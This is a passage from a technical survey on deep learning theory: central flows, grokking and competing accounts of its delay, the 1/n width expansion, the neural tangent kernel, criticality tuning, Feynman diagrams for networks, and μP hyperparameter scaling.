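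They tested the equations on six architectures, including image classifiers, a transformer and Mamba (a newer kind of sequence model), with two loss functions each. They ran the real optimizer and the central flow from the same starting weights. The two generally stayed close, while the path of ordinary small-step descent moved steadily away from the optimizer's. In one image classifier, the sharpness reached the threshold at about step 2,900, and the curvature along another direction reached it at about step 3,600. The central flow followed training through both events and predicted the variance of swings that looked erratic from step to step. Similar equations worked for RMSProp, an optimizer that adjusts the step size of each weight.

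Central flows have all the parts of an effective theory, but they are unusual in keeping every weight and leaving out only the details of the fast swings. These details can be left out because the swings are fast compared with the rest of training and average to zero, so only their variance has a lasting effect. This argument is heuristic and is supported by experiments rather than proof. The equations have an explicit range, full-batch training without momentum, and they become less accurate at large learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They are also usually less accurate for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, than for squared error. Calculating a central flow takes so much computation that the tests used small networks and small datasets.

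### Why the sharpness rises

Both theories take the network's positive α as given. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the sharpness rises, and the central-flows paper still calls the rise theoretically unexplained.

Proofs exist for small models, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) lists results for two-layer linear networks and for regression models with second-order terms. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) uses inputs with one small feature and one large but irrelevant feature. The model increases its weights to fit the small feature, which raises the sharpness, and the large feature then causes the oscillations that lower it. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that, for certain starting weights and learning rates, the sharpness of a very small classifier rises at every step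 until it passes 2/η. This happens because the scores of some examples move towards zero, where the classifier is least certain and the curvature of its loss is highest. In large networks the scores eventually move away from zero, which is why the sharpness drops at the end of training with this loss.

*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports experiments in which sharpness rises more with more data, deeper networks and larger batches. Wider networks tend to sharpen less, and in one infinite-width limit the curvature hardly changes. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the rise as a property of the loss landscape that appears only if the learning rate is low enough for the sharpness to settle above its starting value. These results are not yet enough to calculate α for a large network from its architecture and data.

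### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to complete arithmetic tables. Their best-known experiment used division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The full table has 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. Each number was a separate symbol, so the network had no information about digits or order.

On the division table, the network reached near-perfect accuracy on the training half in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance for the first 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly 100 per cent by about a million. The delay was longest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. On another table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent when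 the training set was 25 to 30 per cent of the table. At that rate, removing five points would multiply the time by about five to eight. Weight decay more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to the training, although the division run used none.

### Embeddings as interacting particles

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) built an effective theory for a simpler version of the task, adding two numbers from 0 to 9. Their model gives each number k a trainable vector E_k, called its embedding. It adds the embeddings of the two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer.

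The model generalizes if the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line. In that case E₅ + E₉ equals E₆ + E₈, so a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 also gives the right answer for 5 + 9, which it has never seen. Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with one that contains only the embeddings:

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{|P|\,\sum_k |E_k|^2}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P} |E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n|^2$$

P is the set of pairs of training sums that have the same answer, and |P| is the number of these pairs. The embeddings behave like particles that exert forces on one another until each pair balances. The decoder acts as an environment that exerts outside forces, which the theory leaves out.

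Whether the forces arrange the embeddings in a line depends on which sums are in the training set. With only the numbers 0 to 3, the pair 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 puts E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂, and the pair 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 puts E₂ halfway between E₁ and E₃. If 1 + 1 is missing, the pair 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 still forces even spacing. If 1 + 2 is missing as well, no condition fixes E₀, and the network has no basis for answering 1 + 1. For the numbers 0 to 9, this counting predicts a sharp change when the training set contains about 40 per cent of the 55 possible sums, and trained networks changed at about that point. The theory also predicts that embeddings line up faster with more data. The networks followed this trend, but their times agreed with the theory only qualitatively.

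To study the delay, Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate and weight decay and sorted the outcomes by whether accuracy passed 90 per cent within 100,000 steps.

| Phase | Training data | Held-back data | Delay between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | None to measure |
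| Confusion | No | No | None to measure |

"Towards Understanding Grokking: An Effective Theory of Representation Learning" attributes grokking to badly chosen hyperparameters. A fast, powerful decoder memorized the sums before the embeddings were organized. Grokking occurred in a narrow range of settings between those that led to comprehension and those that led to memorization. In a transformer, applying dropout to the decoder reduced the time to generalization to under 1,000 steps.

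The decoder therefore controls the delay, but the effective loss does not include it. The theory explains which training sets allow generalization and how the time to generalize varies with their size, but the phase diagram comes from measurement. Liu and colleagues also note that the theory would fail if the decoder treated quite different embeddings as equivalent, because the ordinary distance between them would then be the wrong measure. They assume that the decoder fits the training data perfectly and gives different outputs for different inputs, but they have no estimate, like the 1/√N for an ideal gas, of how large the error is when this assumption fails.

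*GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) applied the particle picture to tasks in which a network learns the structure of a graph, calling the interacting representations "repons". The theory accounts for a transition between generalization and overfitting that the researchers observed when they varied the learning rates of the encoder, which produces the representations, and the decoder. Generalization required a decoder neither too weak nor too powerful.

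### Rival accounts of the delay

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, located the cause in the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Plotted against the norm, the training loss typically looks like an L and the test loss like a U. A network with large starting weights can therefore fit its training data quickly while its test loss stays high, until weight decay shrinks the norm to the bottom of the U. If weight decay of strength λ acts alone, going from a norm W₀ to a smaller norm W₁ takes

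$$t = \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\ln\frac{W_0}{W_1}$$

steps. At a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, which Power and colleagues used for most of their experiments, a tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 steps. With λ = 0.01 it takes 230,000. Using this picture, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives a delay from the same kind of shrinkage and predicts grokking only at intermediate weight decay. If the decay is too weak, the norm hardly changes within a practical run, and if it is too strong, the network never memorises its data.

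*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that grokking results from competition between a part of the network that memorizes and a part that generalizes. The generalizing part takes longer to learn but produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, whereas a general rule needs weights of the same size for any number of examples. The two parts should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and a network that has already grokked should lose its ability to generalize if it is trained further on fewer examples than this. Varma and colleagues observed this "ungrokking", and also "semi-grokking", in which a network generalizes late and only partly. They had predicted both effects beforehand, which supports the theory better than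 explaining delays that were already known.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay in generalization to a network starting in the lazy regime, where its hidden representations hardly change. The network first fits the data with its starting features, as a kernel model would, and later enters the feature-learning or "rich" regime and finds a solution that generalizes. The delay requires starting features that suit the task badly, and enough data to generalize eventually but not so much that training and test loss fall together. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) formally analyzes the fast and slow phases.

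The norm and the lazy regime are hard to separate because large starting weights tend to make a network lazy. Scaling down the network's output or scaling up the targets is a better test because neither changes the starting weights. *Position* (2025) reports that both changes remove the delay, as the lazy-to-rich account predicts. The norm account is consistent with this only if the best norm depends on the scale of the output.

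*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that has no hidden layers to adapt. A theory that attributes grokking to changing representations cannot explain those cases.

Recent experiments have led to different conclusions about the weight norm's role in grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) judged its causal role unclear, although the correlation between the norm and grokking is widely observed. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the norm at chosen values during training and found that the delay depended on the value. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, though the fitted law bends at large norms and leaves out the smallest task. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared runs with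 matched norms and concluded that the signal just before generalization is a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a representation spreads over its available directions. Liu and colleagues saw a similar fall in a transformer in 2022. The two 2026 results can both be right, since the norm could set the speed of a change that shows up as a fall in entropy.

Weight decay may also be unnecessary for grokking. The original division run grokked without it, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds that the delay occurs without regularization in a statistical model. In that model, regularization can change the length of the delay or make the target accuracy unreachable.

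## Wide networks as nearly Gaussian systems: the expansion in one over width

The expansion in one over width includes an estimate of its own error, unlike Liu and colleagues' theory of grokking. It starts from a network with infinitely wide layers, whose statistics theorists can calculate exactly, and adds corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. Physicists correct the ideal gas law for density in much the same way. The expansion is also derived from first principles and has no fitted constants.

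### Gaussian outputs at infinite width

Training starts from random weights, so theorists study the whole collection of networks that the random draw could produce. A neuron's preactivation, z, is the number it receives before the network applies its non-linear function σ. In layer ℓ + 1 it is

$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\,\sigma\big(z_j^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Each weight W is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance C_W/n. The bias b, another adjustable parameter, has variance C_b. Dividing C_W by n keeps the sum of n terms from growing with the width.

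In the first layer the sum runs over the entries of a fixed input, so z is exactly Gaussian at any width. From the second layer on, the terms of the sum are random too. If the values in the layer below are known, each z above them is Gaussian with variance

$$S = C_b + \frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sigma(z_j)^2$$

S varies from one random network to the next, so across networks z follows a mixture of wide and narrow Gaussians, which has fatter tails than a single Gaussian. But S is an average over n neurons, so its random variation shrinks as 1/√n. At infinite width every network has the same S, the mixture becomes a single Gaussian, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

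The same reasoning applies to several inputs at once. The outputs for any set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and mathematicians call a random function with this property a Gaussian process. Its covariance K(x, x′), the average of z(x)z(x′), is what physicists call the two-point function. It passes from layer to layer by the rule

$$K^{(\ell+1)}(x,x') = C_b + C_W\,\big\langle \sigma(z)\,\sigma(z')\big\rangle_{K^{(\ell)}}$$

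where the brackets denote an average over Gaussian z and z′ with the covariance of layer ℓ.

Radford Neal proved in 1996 that networks with one hidden layer converge to Gaussian processes as their width grows, and two groups extended the result to deep networks in 2018. Hanin's *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) gave a new proof for networks whose depth stays fixed as the width grows. The result depends on how the weights are drawn. Neal assumed a distribution with mean zero and finite variance, and *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows that wide networks can converge to non-Gaussian processes under other choices.

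### Why the neural tangent kernel freezes

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives the effect of a training step on one input on the network's output for another. It is a sum over all the weights:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_{\mu}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial w_\mu}$$

For squared error, a small step of gradient descent changes the output f(x) by −η times the sum of Θ(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′) over the training examples, where y′ is the desired output for x′. In general Θ is random and changes during training, so this equation is hard to solve.

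A very small network shows how width simplifies it. Take one hidden layer of n neurons with no non-linear function, and a single number x as input:

$$f = \frac{x}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}V_iU_i, \qquad \Theta(x,x) = \frac{x^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(U_i^2+V_i^2\right)$$

The weights U and V start as Gaussian draws with variance one, and the factor 1/√n does the work that the small variance did before. One step of gradient descent on the loss ½(f − y)² gives

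$$\Delta f = -\eta\,\Theta\,(f-y) + \frac{\eta^2x^2}{n}(f-y)^2f$$

$$\Delta\Theta = -\frac{4\eta x^2}{n}(f-y)\,f + \frac{\eta^2x^2}{n}(f-y)^2\,\Theta$$

The main term of Δf does not shrink with the width, but both terms of ΔΘ are proportional to 1/n. For example, if n = 1,000, x = 1, y = 1, f = 0.5, Θ = 2 and η = 0.1, the step changes the output by 0.1 and the kernel by about 0.0001. Each weight moves only slightly, but all the movements push f in the same direction. Their effects on Θ have the sign of UV, which varies from neuron to neuron, so they mostly cancel.

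At infinite width Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant during training, as Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018. For very small steps and squared error, the outputs on the training examples then have an exact solution:

$$f(t) = y + e^{-\Theta t}\left(f(0)-y\right)$$

Here f and y are lists with one entry per example, Θ is a matrix, and t is the training time. The network behaves like a model that is linear in its parameters, the kind of kernel model theorists use to derive scaling exponents.

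This is the extreme form of the lazy regime. Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, point out that the hidden layers of such a network keep their initial random representations. Its final state also does not depend on the training algorithm, although the results of real training do. The hidden layers stay frozen only if the weights are scaled suitably with width, as with the 1/√n in the example.

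### Free and interacting theories

Physicists have a standard way to correct a Gaussian theory. They work with the action, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of a configuration. For one input and an infinitely wide layer without fluctuations in S, the action is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron:

$$\text{action} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i z_i^2$$

No term contains two neurons, so the neurons are statistically independent. Particle physicists call a theory with an action of this form free, because its particles pass one another without any effect. At finite width the action gains a term that couples every pair of neurons:

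$$\text{action} \approx \frac{1}{2K}\sum_i z_i^2 - \frac{\lambda}{8}\sum_{i,j} z_i^2z_j^2$$

The coupling λ is of order 1/n, and K also changes by an amount of that order. In physics, a term like the one with coupling λ represents an interaction between particles. Neurons in the same layer don't send signals to each other, but they all receive signals from the layer below. If that layer has large values, S is large for all of them, and this shared variance makes the sizes of their values correlated. When λ is small, physicists treat the interaction as weak and use perturbation theory to calculate its effects in powers of λ.

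Yaida applied this method to networks of any depth with any non-linear activation function in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (2019). Boris Hanin describes it as the first systematic account of finite-width corrections. Earlier calculations had covered particular quantities in linear and ReLU networks. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), by Hanin and Mihai Nica, calculated the second moment of the NTK by summing over paths through the network.

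James Halverson, Anindita Maiti and Keegan Stoner then made the first systematic study of the correspondence between neural networks and quantum field theory, the physics of interacting particles. Physicists also use the correspondence to build field theories from networks, and *Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width* (2026) continues that work.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, which grew out of a collaboration with Hanin, develops Yaida's method into a theory of training. Roberts and Yaida expand the trained network's output f around its value at the starting weights, as an infinite series in the derivatives of f. At infinite width, only f and its first derivative matter. At order 1/n, the second and third derivatives also matter, and higher derivatives contribute only at order 1/n² or smaller. To order 1/n, the trained network's output is nearly Gaussian, depends on the learning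 algorithm, and reflects some adaptation of the hidden layers.

### Tuning the starting weights to criticality

All these calculations proceed one layer at a time. The deep linear network, which has no non-linear function, is the simplest case. With no biases, the rule for the two-point function becomes

$$K^{(\ell+1)} = C_W K^{(\ell)}, \qquad K^{(\ell)} = (C_W)^{\ell}\,K^{(0)}$$

where K⁽⁰⁾ is the average squared entry of the input. With C_W = 1.1, the signal's variance grows about 14,000-fold over 100 layers. With C_W = 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its starting value. In either case the output is far from the ordinary-sized numbers the network has to learn, and most of the information about the input is lost. Only C_W = 1 preserves the signal.

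Roberts and Yaida call this tuning criticality, after the critical temperature of a magnet. Iron atoms point in random directions above that temperature and line up below it. At the critical temperature, the magnet is in neither state and looks similar at every scale. Similarly, a network at C_W = 1 has the same two-point function in every layer.

The critical values depend on the non-linear function. ReLU halves the average square of z, so the rule for a single input is K → C_b + C_W K/2, and the critical values are C_W = 2 and C_b = 0. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. For small K, the average of tanh² is about K − 2K². At C_W = 1 and C_b = 0, each layer subtracts about 2K², and K falls roughly as 1/(2ℓ). This decay follows a power law rather than an exponential, so the signal survives through many layers. Roberts and Yaida list some functions, such as the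 sigmoid, for which no critical setting exists. Engineers had long known that deep networks train badly unless the starting weights are well chosen, so the theory's result that tuning matters is a retrodiction.

### The four-point function of a deep linear network

If the preactivations were exactly Gaussian, the two-point function would determine their entire distribution. The simplest quantity that can show a departure from Gaussianity is the four-point function, the average of a product of four preactivations. Let Q be the average of z_i²z_k² for two different neurons in the same layer. If the neurons are independent, Q = K², where K is the average of z_i².

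Given the values in layer ℓ, the neurons in layer ℓ + 1 of a linear network are independent Gaussians that share the variance S = (C_W/n) Σ z_j². The average of z_i²z_k² is therefore the average of S²:

$$Q^{(\ell+1)} = \frac{C_W^2}{n^2}\sum_{j,k=1}^{n}\big\langle z_j^2z_k^2\big\rangle$$

The sum has n(n − 1) terms with different neurons, each equal to Q. The other n terms are fourth powers of a single z. They equal 3Q, because the average fourth power of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance. The total is (n² + 2n)Q, so

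$$Q^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)Q^{(\ell)}$$

The first layer is exactly Gaussian, so Q = K² there. At the critical value C_W = 1, K stays fixed and every further layer multiplies Q by 1 + 2/n:

$$\frac{Q^{(\ell)}}{K^2} = \left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)^{\ell-1} = 1+\frac{2(\ell-1)}{n}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

The formula is exact, so we can use it to test the expansion. The table gives Q/K² for a width of 100. A value of 1 would mean independent neurons.

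| Layer | Exact value | Up to the 1/n term | Up to the 1/n² term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 30 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 7.10 | 2.98 | 4.92 |
| 200 | 51.5 | 4.98 | 12.9 |

At 10 layers, Q is about 20 per cent above the Gaussian value, and the 1/n term accounts for nearly all of the excess. At 100 layers, the exact value is seven times the Gaussian one, and the first correction gives less than half of it. Adding the next term reduces the error but is still not accurate enough. The expansion therefore fails when the depth approaches the width.

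The excess also measures how much random networks differ from one another. Across random initializations, the average of z² over the neurons in a layer has mean K and variance K²[(1 + 2/n)^ℓ − 1]. With n = 100, the standard deviation is 47 per cent of the mean at layer 10 and 2.5 times the mean at layer 100. At layer 100 the median is only about 0.37 of the mean, because the signal has shrunk in most networks and grown very large in a few. Tuning C_W cannot prevent this, since C_W controls only the mean.

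### Depth over width as the expansion parameter

Because each layer adds about 2/n to the excess, the total depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n. If both grow with their ratio fixed, Q/K² approaches

$$e^{2L/n}$$

The part of the six-point function that lower-order functions do not determine is about 12(L/n)² in units of K³. At L/n = 0.01, this is about 0.0012, while the corresponding part of the four-point function is 0.02. A theorist can therefore keep the two-point and four-point functions, drop the rest, and estimate the resulting error.

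Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes of L/n. When L/n is close to zero, the infinite-width theory is accurate, but the network is not deep in any useful sense. When L/n is small but not negligible, the neurons interact weakly and the first correction is enough. When L/n is much larger than one, random networks vary so much that the theory cannot describe them and they are unusable. Roberts and Yaida expect most practical networks to be in the middle regime. Cohen and colleagues' image classifier, with two hidden layers of width 200, has L/n = 3/200, and a linear network of that shape would have an excess of about 2 per cent at its output.

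The boundary of the usable regime depends on the architecture. Roberts and Yaida estimate an optimal ratio of depth to width, and find that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raise this ratio. Whether or not the layers have equal widths, each hidden layer of width n that the signal has passed through multiplies Q by 1 + 2/n, so a single layer of width 10 has about as much effect as nine layers of width 100.

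Yaida's recursion gives the corresponding result for non-linear networks. For one input and layers of equal width, write Q = K² + V/n. To leading order,

$$V^{(\ell+1)} = C_W^2\left(\langle\sigma^4\rangle-\langle\sigma^2\rangle^2\right)+\chi^2\,V^{(\ell)}, \qquad \chi = \frac{dK^{(\ell+1)}}{dK^{(\ell)}}$$

The first term is new variation from the finite number of neurons in layer ℓ, and the second is variation inherited from earlier layers. The factor χ is the response of the next layer's two-point function to a small change in this layer's. Inherited variation grows exponentially with depth if χ is above one and dies out exponentially if χ is below one. The recursion has simple solutions at criticality.

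| Network | Critical C_W | Excess Q/K² − 1, for many layers | Depth at which the excess is 20% (n = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2L/n | about 10 |
| ReLU | 2 | 5L/n | about 5 |
| tanh | 1 | 2L/(3n) | about 30 |

In all three cases the excess grows in proportion to L/n, but the constant of proportionality differs by a factor of 7.5 between ReLU and tanh, so a value of L/n that is safe for one network can be too large for another. Yaida compares the change from layer to layer to a renormalization-group flow, in which physicists track a system from small scales to large ones.

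### Feynman diagrams for networks

The algebra quickly gets longer with more inputs and higher-point functions. Particle physicists faced the same problem, and Richard Feynman addressed it by representing each term of a calculation as a drawing, with rules for turning the drawing back into a formula.

Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, adapted these drawings to find how a quantity scales with width. Their method can be put into words for the average of f⁴ in the small linear network above, with its weights U and V:

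1. Draw four dots, one for each copy of f. Each dot has one line end for U and one for V.
2. Join the four U ends in pairs and the four V ends in pairs, because the average of a product of independent Gaussian weights is non-zero only if every weight appears with a partner.
3. Count a factor of 1/√n for each dot and a factor of n for each closed loop, because each loop leaves one free choice among the n neurons.

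If the U lines and V lines join the same pairs of dots, the drawing splits into two separate loops and contributes n² × 1/n² = 1. If they join different pairs, one loop runs through all four dots and contributes n × 1/n² = 1/n. There are three ways to pair the U ends and three ways to pair the V ends. Three of the nine combinations give two loops and six give one:

$$\langle f^4\rangle = \left(3+\frac{6}{n}\right)x^4 = 3\left(1+\frac{2}{n}\right)x^4$$

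The 3 is the Gaussian value, and the connected diagrams give the same factor of 1 + 2/n as the recursion from one layer to the next.

Dyer and Gur-Ari generalized this counting into a rule for any average that involves f and its derivatives. They proved the rule for deep linear networks, for ReLU networks when all inputs are equal, and for smooth non-linear functions with one hidden layer, but it is a conjecture for other deep networks. They tested it on networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192, averaging over 1,000 random starts at each width. For the average that determines how fast the NTK starts to change, the rule gives a width exponent of −1, and the fitted exponents were −0.98 for linear networks, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh.

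The rule gives only an upper limit on the power of n, not the constant in front, and the limit is not always reached. In one test the limit was −1, but the power was −2.01 for both linear and ReLU networks. *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) extends the diagrams to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

Dyer and Gur-Ari also used the conjecture to simplify the equations for training at finite width. The rate at which the NTK changes depends on a function of three inputs, whose own rate of change depends on a function of four, and so on indefinitely. The survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) discusses where this chain can be cut. By the conjecture, functions of five or more inputs affect the result only at order 1/n², so at order 1/n they can be set to zero and the remaining equations solved explicitly.

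Banta, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Structures of Neural Network Effective Theories*, drew diagrams that also give the constants, for any non-linear function. In their diagrams for the four-point function, four external lines represent preactivations in layer ℓ + 1. The lines meet in pairs at two vertices, and each vertex has a factor of 1/n and attaches to one neuron in layer ℓ. If both vertices attach to the same neuron, there are n choices, so the total is n × 1/n² = 1/n. This is the new variation in Yaida's recursion. If they attach to different neurons, there are about n² choices, but the two neurons are correlated only through the layers below, which contributes another factor of 1/n. The total is again of order 1/n, and this is the inherited variation.

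The diagrams also show that setting χ to one stops exponential growth or decay in all the higher-point functions. In every diagram, the inherited part enters through the same sub-diagram, χ, once for each pair of outside lines, so the four-point function inherits a factor of χ², the six-point function χ³, and so on. If each function needed its own tuning, C_W and C_b would be too few settings to satisfy them all. Banta and colleagues showed that the single condition on χ is enough, to leading order in 1/n, for two families of non-linear functions, one that includes ReLU and another that includes tanh.

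Their diagrams cover only preactivations, which describe the network before training. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, extended the diagrams to the NTK. They draw preactivations as solid lines and NTK fluctuations as dotted lines, and give rules for the vertices where the lines meet. With these rules they showed that the criticality result also holds for the NTK, so the same starting weights also keep the gradients stable in deep networks.

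They also proved that the average of Θ(x, x) in a ReLU network has no finite-width correction at any order. In the small linear network, too, the mean of Θ(x, x) is 2x² at every width, because each U² and V² averages to one. Individual networks still differ from that mean, by about 10 per cent when n = 100.

Roberts and Yaida's book contains no plots comparing the formulas with real networks. They say they checked every formula by computer but saw little to learn from printing overlapping curves. Guillen and colleagues published such a comparison, using up to a million random networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. They measured the two-point function and the NTK in the fourth layer for two different inputs. The infinite-width values were visibly off in narrow networks, while the values with the 1/n correction matched the samples down to a width of about 20. All of these networks were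 untrained, so the comparison doesn't test the theory's predictions for trained ones.

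## What the width expansion predicts about trained networks, and where it fails

Roberts and Yaida's theory makes three main claims about trained networks: suitable starting weights keep gradients stable in deep networks, the hidden layers of a network of width n adapt to the data by an amount of order 1/n, and some ratio of depth to width works best. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second depends on how the weights scale with width, and a rival theory predicts this adaptation, called feature learning, even at infinite width. The third has been calculated but not directly tested.

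### Stable gradients

Guillen and colleagues tested the first claim on ReLU networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to 30 layers, averaging over 1,000 random initializations. At the critical value C_W = 2, the average NTK grew in proportion to depth, as expected if each layer contributes a similar amount. Larger values made it grow exponentially, and smaller values made it shrink exponentially.

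Their samples also agreed with their proof that the average of Θ(x, x) in a ReLU network has no finite-width correction. The average for two different inputs did need a correction, which shrank as the width grew. ReLU halves the average of z² whatever the variance S, so variation in S between networks averages out. For two inputs, the average of σ(z)σ(z′) also depends nonlinearly on the correlation between z and z′, so variation in that correlation leaves a remainder of order 1/n. Generalization depends on the entries of Θ for different inputs, which need this correction.

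Tuning the starting weights matters less in modern architectures such as transformers, which have residual connections and rescale the signal between blocks. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang skipped the criticality calculation in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization* (2023) because these two features mostly prevent exploding and vanishing gradients.

### How far the hidden layers adapt

Halverson (2025) objects in *Oxford Lectures on Physics for AI* that an infinitely wide network with a frozen NTK only interpolates between its training examples, and that this isn't learning in the usual sense. Guillen and colleagues cite several studies that found considerable differences between real networks and the frozen kernel's predictions.

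The small linear network from the derivation of the NTK, f = (x/√n) Σ VᵢUᵢ, shows how much a finite width changes this. For x = 1, squared error and very small steps, training follows

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\Theta\,(f-y), \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = -\frac{4}{n}(f-y)\,f$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dΘ/df = 4f/(nΘ), so Θ² − 4f²/n stays constant. If the network starts with f = 0 and Θ = 2, then

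$$\Theta = 2\sqrt{1+\frac{f^2}{n}} = 2\left(1+\frac{f^2}{2n}-\frac{f^4}{8n^2}+\dots\right)$$

The 1/n term is the feature learning that the expansion predicts. With n = 1,000 and a target of 1, the kernel grows by 0.05 per cent. But the series converges only while f² is smaller than n. With the same n and a target of 100, the kernel grows to 3.3 times its initial value, while the expansion to order 1/n predicts six times.

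Width alone therefore does not determine how much a network adapts. Multiplying the target by 100 has the same effect as dividing the output by 100, so rescaling either one can move a network of fixed width from one regime to the other. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights barely moved, although the loss still fell.

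### Feature learning at infinite width

The same trick works at infinite width. The main change is to divide the output by n rather than √n, so the output starts close to zero and the weights have to move further to fit the targets. Simon and colleagues trace the trick from work on networks with one hidden layer to papers by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and by Yang and Hu in 2021, which extended it to any depth.

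In the small network, the new output is f = (x/n) Σ VᵢUᵢ. Its kernel is n times smaller, so the learning rate has to be n times larger for the output to change at the same speed. With a learning rate of nη₀, where η₀ does not depend on width, one step changes each Uᵢ by −η₀(f − y)xVᵢ, which is √n times larger than the change under the earlier scaling. Repeating the calculation above, with the learning rate's factor of n included in the kernel, gives 2√(1 + f²). Fitting a target of 1 now increases the kernel by 41 per cent at every width.

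Yang and Hu wrote learning rates and starting variances as constants times powers of the width, then asked which powers let training progress at infinite width without exploding. Every acceptable choice leads to one of two limits, one in which the hidden layers stay frozen and one in which they evolve. The scaling for the second limit is called maximal update parameterization, or μP.

### Yaida's family of scalings

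Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, connected the two scalings through a number s between 0 and 1. The hidden layers keep their critical starting weights, and the variance of the output layer's starting weights shrinks by a factor of nˢ. Setting s = 0 gives neural-tangent scaling, which freezes the NTK, and s = 1 gives μP. Yaida credits Yang and Hu with noticing that the output layer need not obey the criticality condition. A very small starting output does no harm if the learning rate times the NTK stays of order one.

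The amount of feature learning is then proportional to

$$\gamma = \frac{L}{n^{1-s}}$$

In the small network, the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + f²/n^(1−s)). The table shows how much the kernel grows when the network fits a target of 1, and by what factor depth must increase to keep γ fixed when the width quadruples.

| s | Scaling | Kernel growth at n = 1,000 | Kernel growth at n = 100,000 | Depth factor |
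|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neural-tangent | 0.05% | 0.0005% | 4 |
| 1/2 | Halfway | 1.6% | 0.16% | 2 |
| 1 | μP | 41% | 41% | 1 |

At fixed depth, only networks under μP keep learning features as they widen, which agrees with Yang and Hu's two limits. A network that also gets deeper can keep learning features for any s. The expansion works when γ is small. Under μP, γ equals the depth, so it is never small, and theorists need methods that do not rely on small corrections. The calculation also requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU because of its kink at zero. Yaida considers this a minor limitation because ReLU has shown no advantage over similar smooth functions.

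This result complicates the claim that some ratio of depth to width is best. If the best network has the right amount of feature learning, the quantity to tune is γ, which equals L/n only when s = 0. Under μP, the claim would be about the best depth. Training networks of different shapes with the same number of weights could test the claim. For example, ten million weights can form 10 layers of width 1,000, where L/n is 0.01, or 40 layers of width 500, where it is 0.08. Neither Guillen and colleagues nor Dinan and colleagues made such a comparison, so the best ratio remains a theoretical estimate.

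### Transferring hyperparameters

Hyperparameters are the settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. Trying many values on a very large model is too expensive, so engineers would like to tune a small model and reuse its settings. Under the usual conventions, this fails for the learning rate.

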